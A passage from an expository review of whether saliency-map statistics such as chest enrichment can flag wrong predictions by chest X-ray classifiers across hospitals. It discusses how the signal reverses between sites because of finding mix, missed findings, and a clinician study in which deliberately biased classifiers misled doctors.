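According to Chapagai and colleagues, confident false alarms have plausible maps because strong evidence for a finding usually lies in the chest whether or not the disease is present. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1, meaning that the chest had less saliency than it would in an even map, so a rule that warned only in those cases would rarely give a warning.

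Enrichment could still have added information, because it measures where the evidence lies and not how much there is. For flagged findings, its correlation with the margin was never stronger than 0.15 in either direction, so confidence did not already contain the same information. Enrichment failed to improve the detector because the location of the evidence gave little indication of whether a flag was correct.

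In the preprint *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern, which they found by eye. They trained classifiers on Stanford radiographs and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. Among the DenseNet's pneumothorax predictions with a probability of at least 0.9, the Grad-CAM maps focused on the upper right lung for 15 of the 18 correct predictions and all 8 false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned where pneumothorax tends to appear in the Stanford data, though they describe the maps as only suggestive evidence.

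A prediction can also be wrong because the classifier gives a real abnormality the wrong name. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,528 integrated gradients maps from three networks on VinDr-CXR. When the networks predicted the wrong finding, the maps still had more saliency on annotated abnormalities than expected by chance, and the displayed heatmaps highlighted real disease. A doctor who checked only whether the heatmap lay on something abnormal would have accepted these errors.

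Zain and colleagues had little better evidence for correct predictions, where the share of saliency inside the annotated boxes was at most 0.153. They used one dataset and coarse boxes, and their method of choosing which class to explain left out pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. Their DenseNet also narrowly failed the random-weights test, with a correlation of 0.512 between its maps before and after randomisation, so its maps are less trustworthy than those of the other two networks.

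### The reversal between hospitals

The DenseNet result in Hanoi shows that a check can seem reasonable at one hospital and do harm at another. At the NIH, among flags with the same margin and mirror-image agreement, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often. Enrichment therefore had a weight of −0.071 in the detector, so an increase of one standard deviation in enrichment multiplied the estimated odds that a flag was correct by e^(−0.071), or 0.93.

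In the Hanoi data, predictions with more concentrated maps were more often correct, so the weight fitted on NIH data had the wrong sign. When the researchers refitted the detector with Hanoi labels, the weight became +0.348, an odds ratio of 1.42. Enrichment still did not significantly improve detection (gain 0.009, 95% interval −0.008 to 0.024).

"Reversal" may overstate the change, because enrichment alone was close to uninformative at the NIH, where it scored 0.484 (interval 0.468 to 0.502). Mirror-image agreement also transferred badly. It scored 0.549 at the NIH and 0.489 in Hanoi, where a detector that used it did worse than the margin alone.

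LIME and SHAP showed the same change, so Grad-CAM is unlikely to be the cause. For the DenseNet, LIME enrichment scored 0.496 at the NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi, and SHAP enrichment scored 0.454 and 0.556. At Stanford, LIME enrichment scored only 0.411, so wrong flags tended to have more concentrated maps than correct ones.

Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose every flag for finding A has an enrichment of 1.9, every flag for finding B has 1.3, and each finding has 100 flags at each of two hospitals:

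| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags for A | 40 | 60 |
| Correct flags for B | 60 | 40 |
| Area under the curve within A or B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area under the curve for all flags | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Enrichment cannot separate correct flags from wrong ones within either finding. When all flags are pooled, higher enrichment seems to go with correct flags at one hospital and wrong flags at the other. This happens because enrichment is related to which finding was flagged, and the findings differ in how often their flags are correct.

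The real data fit this explanation. Within single findings, the DenseNet's median area was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, which are much closer than 0.484 and 0.618. In Hanoi, for example, the DenseNet flagged infiltration 195 times, but only 58 radiographs there had it, so at least 70% of these flags were wrong. Infiltration also had one of the lowest median enrichments, at 1.334, so these flags alone would make low enrichment look like a sign of error.

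Label errors may also have contributed. Some "false" flags at the NIH are probably real findings that the report-based labels missed. If their maps look like those of other correct flags, these errors would move the measured area towards 0.5, which could hide a useful signal but not reverse it. For example, if the true area were 0.618 and a fifth of the flags labelled false were really correct, the measured area would be 0.8 × 0.618 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.594.

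The hospitals also took their radiographs differently. In Hanoi, the X-rays always passed through the patient from back to front, but 38% of the NIH radiographs were taken from front to back. The study was not designed to separate the effect of beam direction from the other effects.

### Missed findings

When the DenseNet did not flag a finding, a map concentrated on the chest suggested at all three sites that it had missed one. Enrichment scored 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, so missed findings usually had more saliency on the chest than correct negatives did.

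Chapagai and colleagues explain these cases as near misses, in which the evidence for the disease was strong but fell just short of the threshold. The margin also detects near misses, and scored between 0.697 and 0.842. Giving empty maps an enrichment of 1 may strengthen the pattern, because most empty maps belong to correct negatives.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in maps for confident misses, which highlighted the edges of the image. The two results are compatible because these misses had probabilities of 0.1 or less, which were not near the threshold. Zhang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant cues led the network to predict no pneumothorax. But a Grad-CAM map of the pneumothorax score keeps only evidence for pneumothorax, so the saliency at the edges may just be the little evidence there was.

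Missed findings are also the only case where enrichment clearly improved the detector, and only after refitting with labels from the new hospital. The gains were 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. The largest gain came where confidence was weakest, as *A Canary in the Neural Mine* would predict. But enrichment did not help with flagged findings, where confidence was also weak, so weak confidence alone is not enough for enrichment to help.

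A hospital would need its own labelled cases to obtain these gains. Chapagai and colleagues think such cases are better used to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores. The classifiers missed almost all edema at Stanford because the NIH thresholds were wrong for that hospital, and correcting the thresholds doesn't require a heatmap.

### How far the result extends

The main study tested one summary of each map, its concentration on the whole chest. Chapagai and colleagues note that other statistics, such as how much the explanation methods disagree, might behave differently. A smaller region might also be more informative, but the most relevant region is the diseased area, which nobody has outlined yet for a new patient.

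The evidence from LIME and SHAP is more limited than the evidence from Grad-CAM, because the researchers computed LIME and SHAP maps for at most 500 radiographs per site. They did not test explanation methods designed for transformers. They added the analyses of single findings and the refitted detectors to their original plan. Most estimates for single findings had intervals about 0.2 wide, so the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit for a particular finding.

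*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026), a preprint, measured saliency in a different region, the border of the image. If classifiers failed on new photographs because they relied on the borders, wrong predictions should have had more saliency there. Instead, average border enrichment was lower for wrong predictions (0.765) than for correct ones (0.875). With only six predictions in each group, the difference was not significant, and the comparison could easily have missed a useful signal.

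### What clinicians do with a misplaced heatmap

A heatmap might help a person notice an error even if its regional score fails as an automatic warning. Chapagai and colleagues did not test this, but an earlier randomised study did, as described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest radiographs. About half the clinicians saw heatmaps beside the classifier's predictions. Some classifiers were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density.

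Without any predictions, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how predictions changed this.

| Classifier | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased classifiers. The estimated improvement was 2.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a worthwhile benefit is still possible, but the study is not a good reason to rely on one.

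These biased classifiers should have been easy to catch. In one case, the saliency lay clearly outside the lungs, so a lung score would have been low, yet some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The false alarms in the three-site study would be harder to notice, because most of their maps looked normal.

Heatmaps may add little even when the classifier is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the classifier's predictions and 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added. The increase from adding the maps was not significant, and part of it could have come from rereading the same scans.

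### Monitoring a whole hospital

Regional scores may be more useful for detecting changes across many patients. A hospital that tracked the scores for each finding separately could have noticed that the DenseNet's enrichment fell at Stanford and in Hanoi.

But the classifier's accuracy fell at only one of the two sites. On the findings each site's labels have in common with the NIH's, the DenseNet's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. Cleaner labels may explain the rise, but a monitor that treated lower enrichment as a sign of lower accuracy would have warned of a drop at both sites.

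Stable saliency maps don't guarantee reliable predicted probabilities either. Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Mamun and colleagues in which the share of saliency inside the lungs stayed largely the same on external data, while calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) got worse.

Confidence can also become misleading at a new hospital. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct their classifiers' probabilities by dividing each class score by a constant chosen on Stanford data. The constants were below 1, which moved every probability further from 0.5. On MIMIC-CXR, average confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and finding, such as from 0.833 to 0.864 for the ResNet on pneumothorax. Dividing all scores for a finding by the same constant does not change their order, so confidence can still help to rank cases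 for review even when its percentages are wrong. A hospital can measure that error only by comparing predictions with confirmed diagnoses from its own patients.
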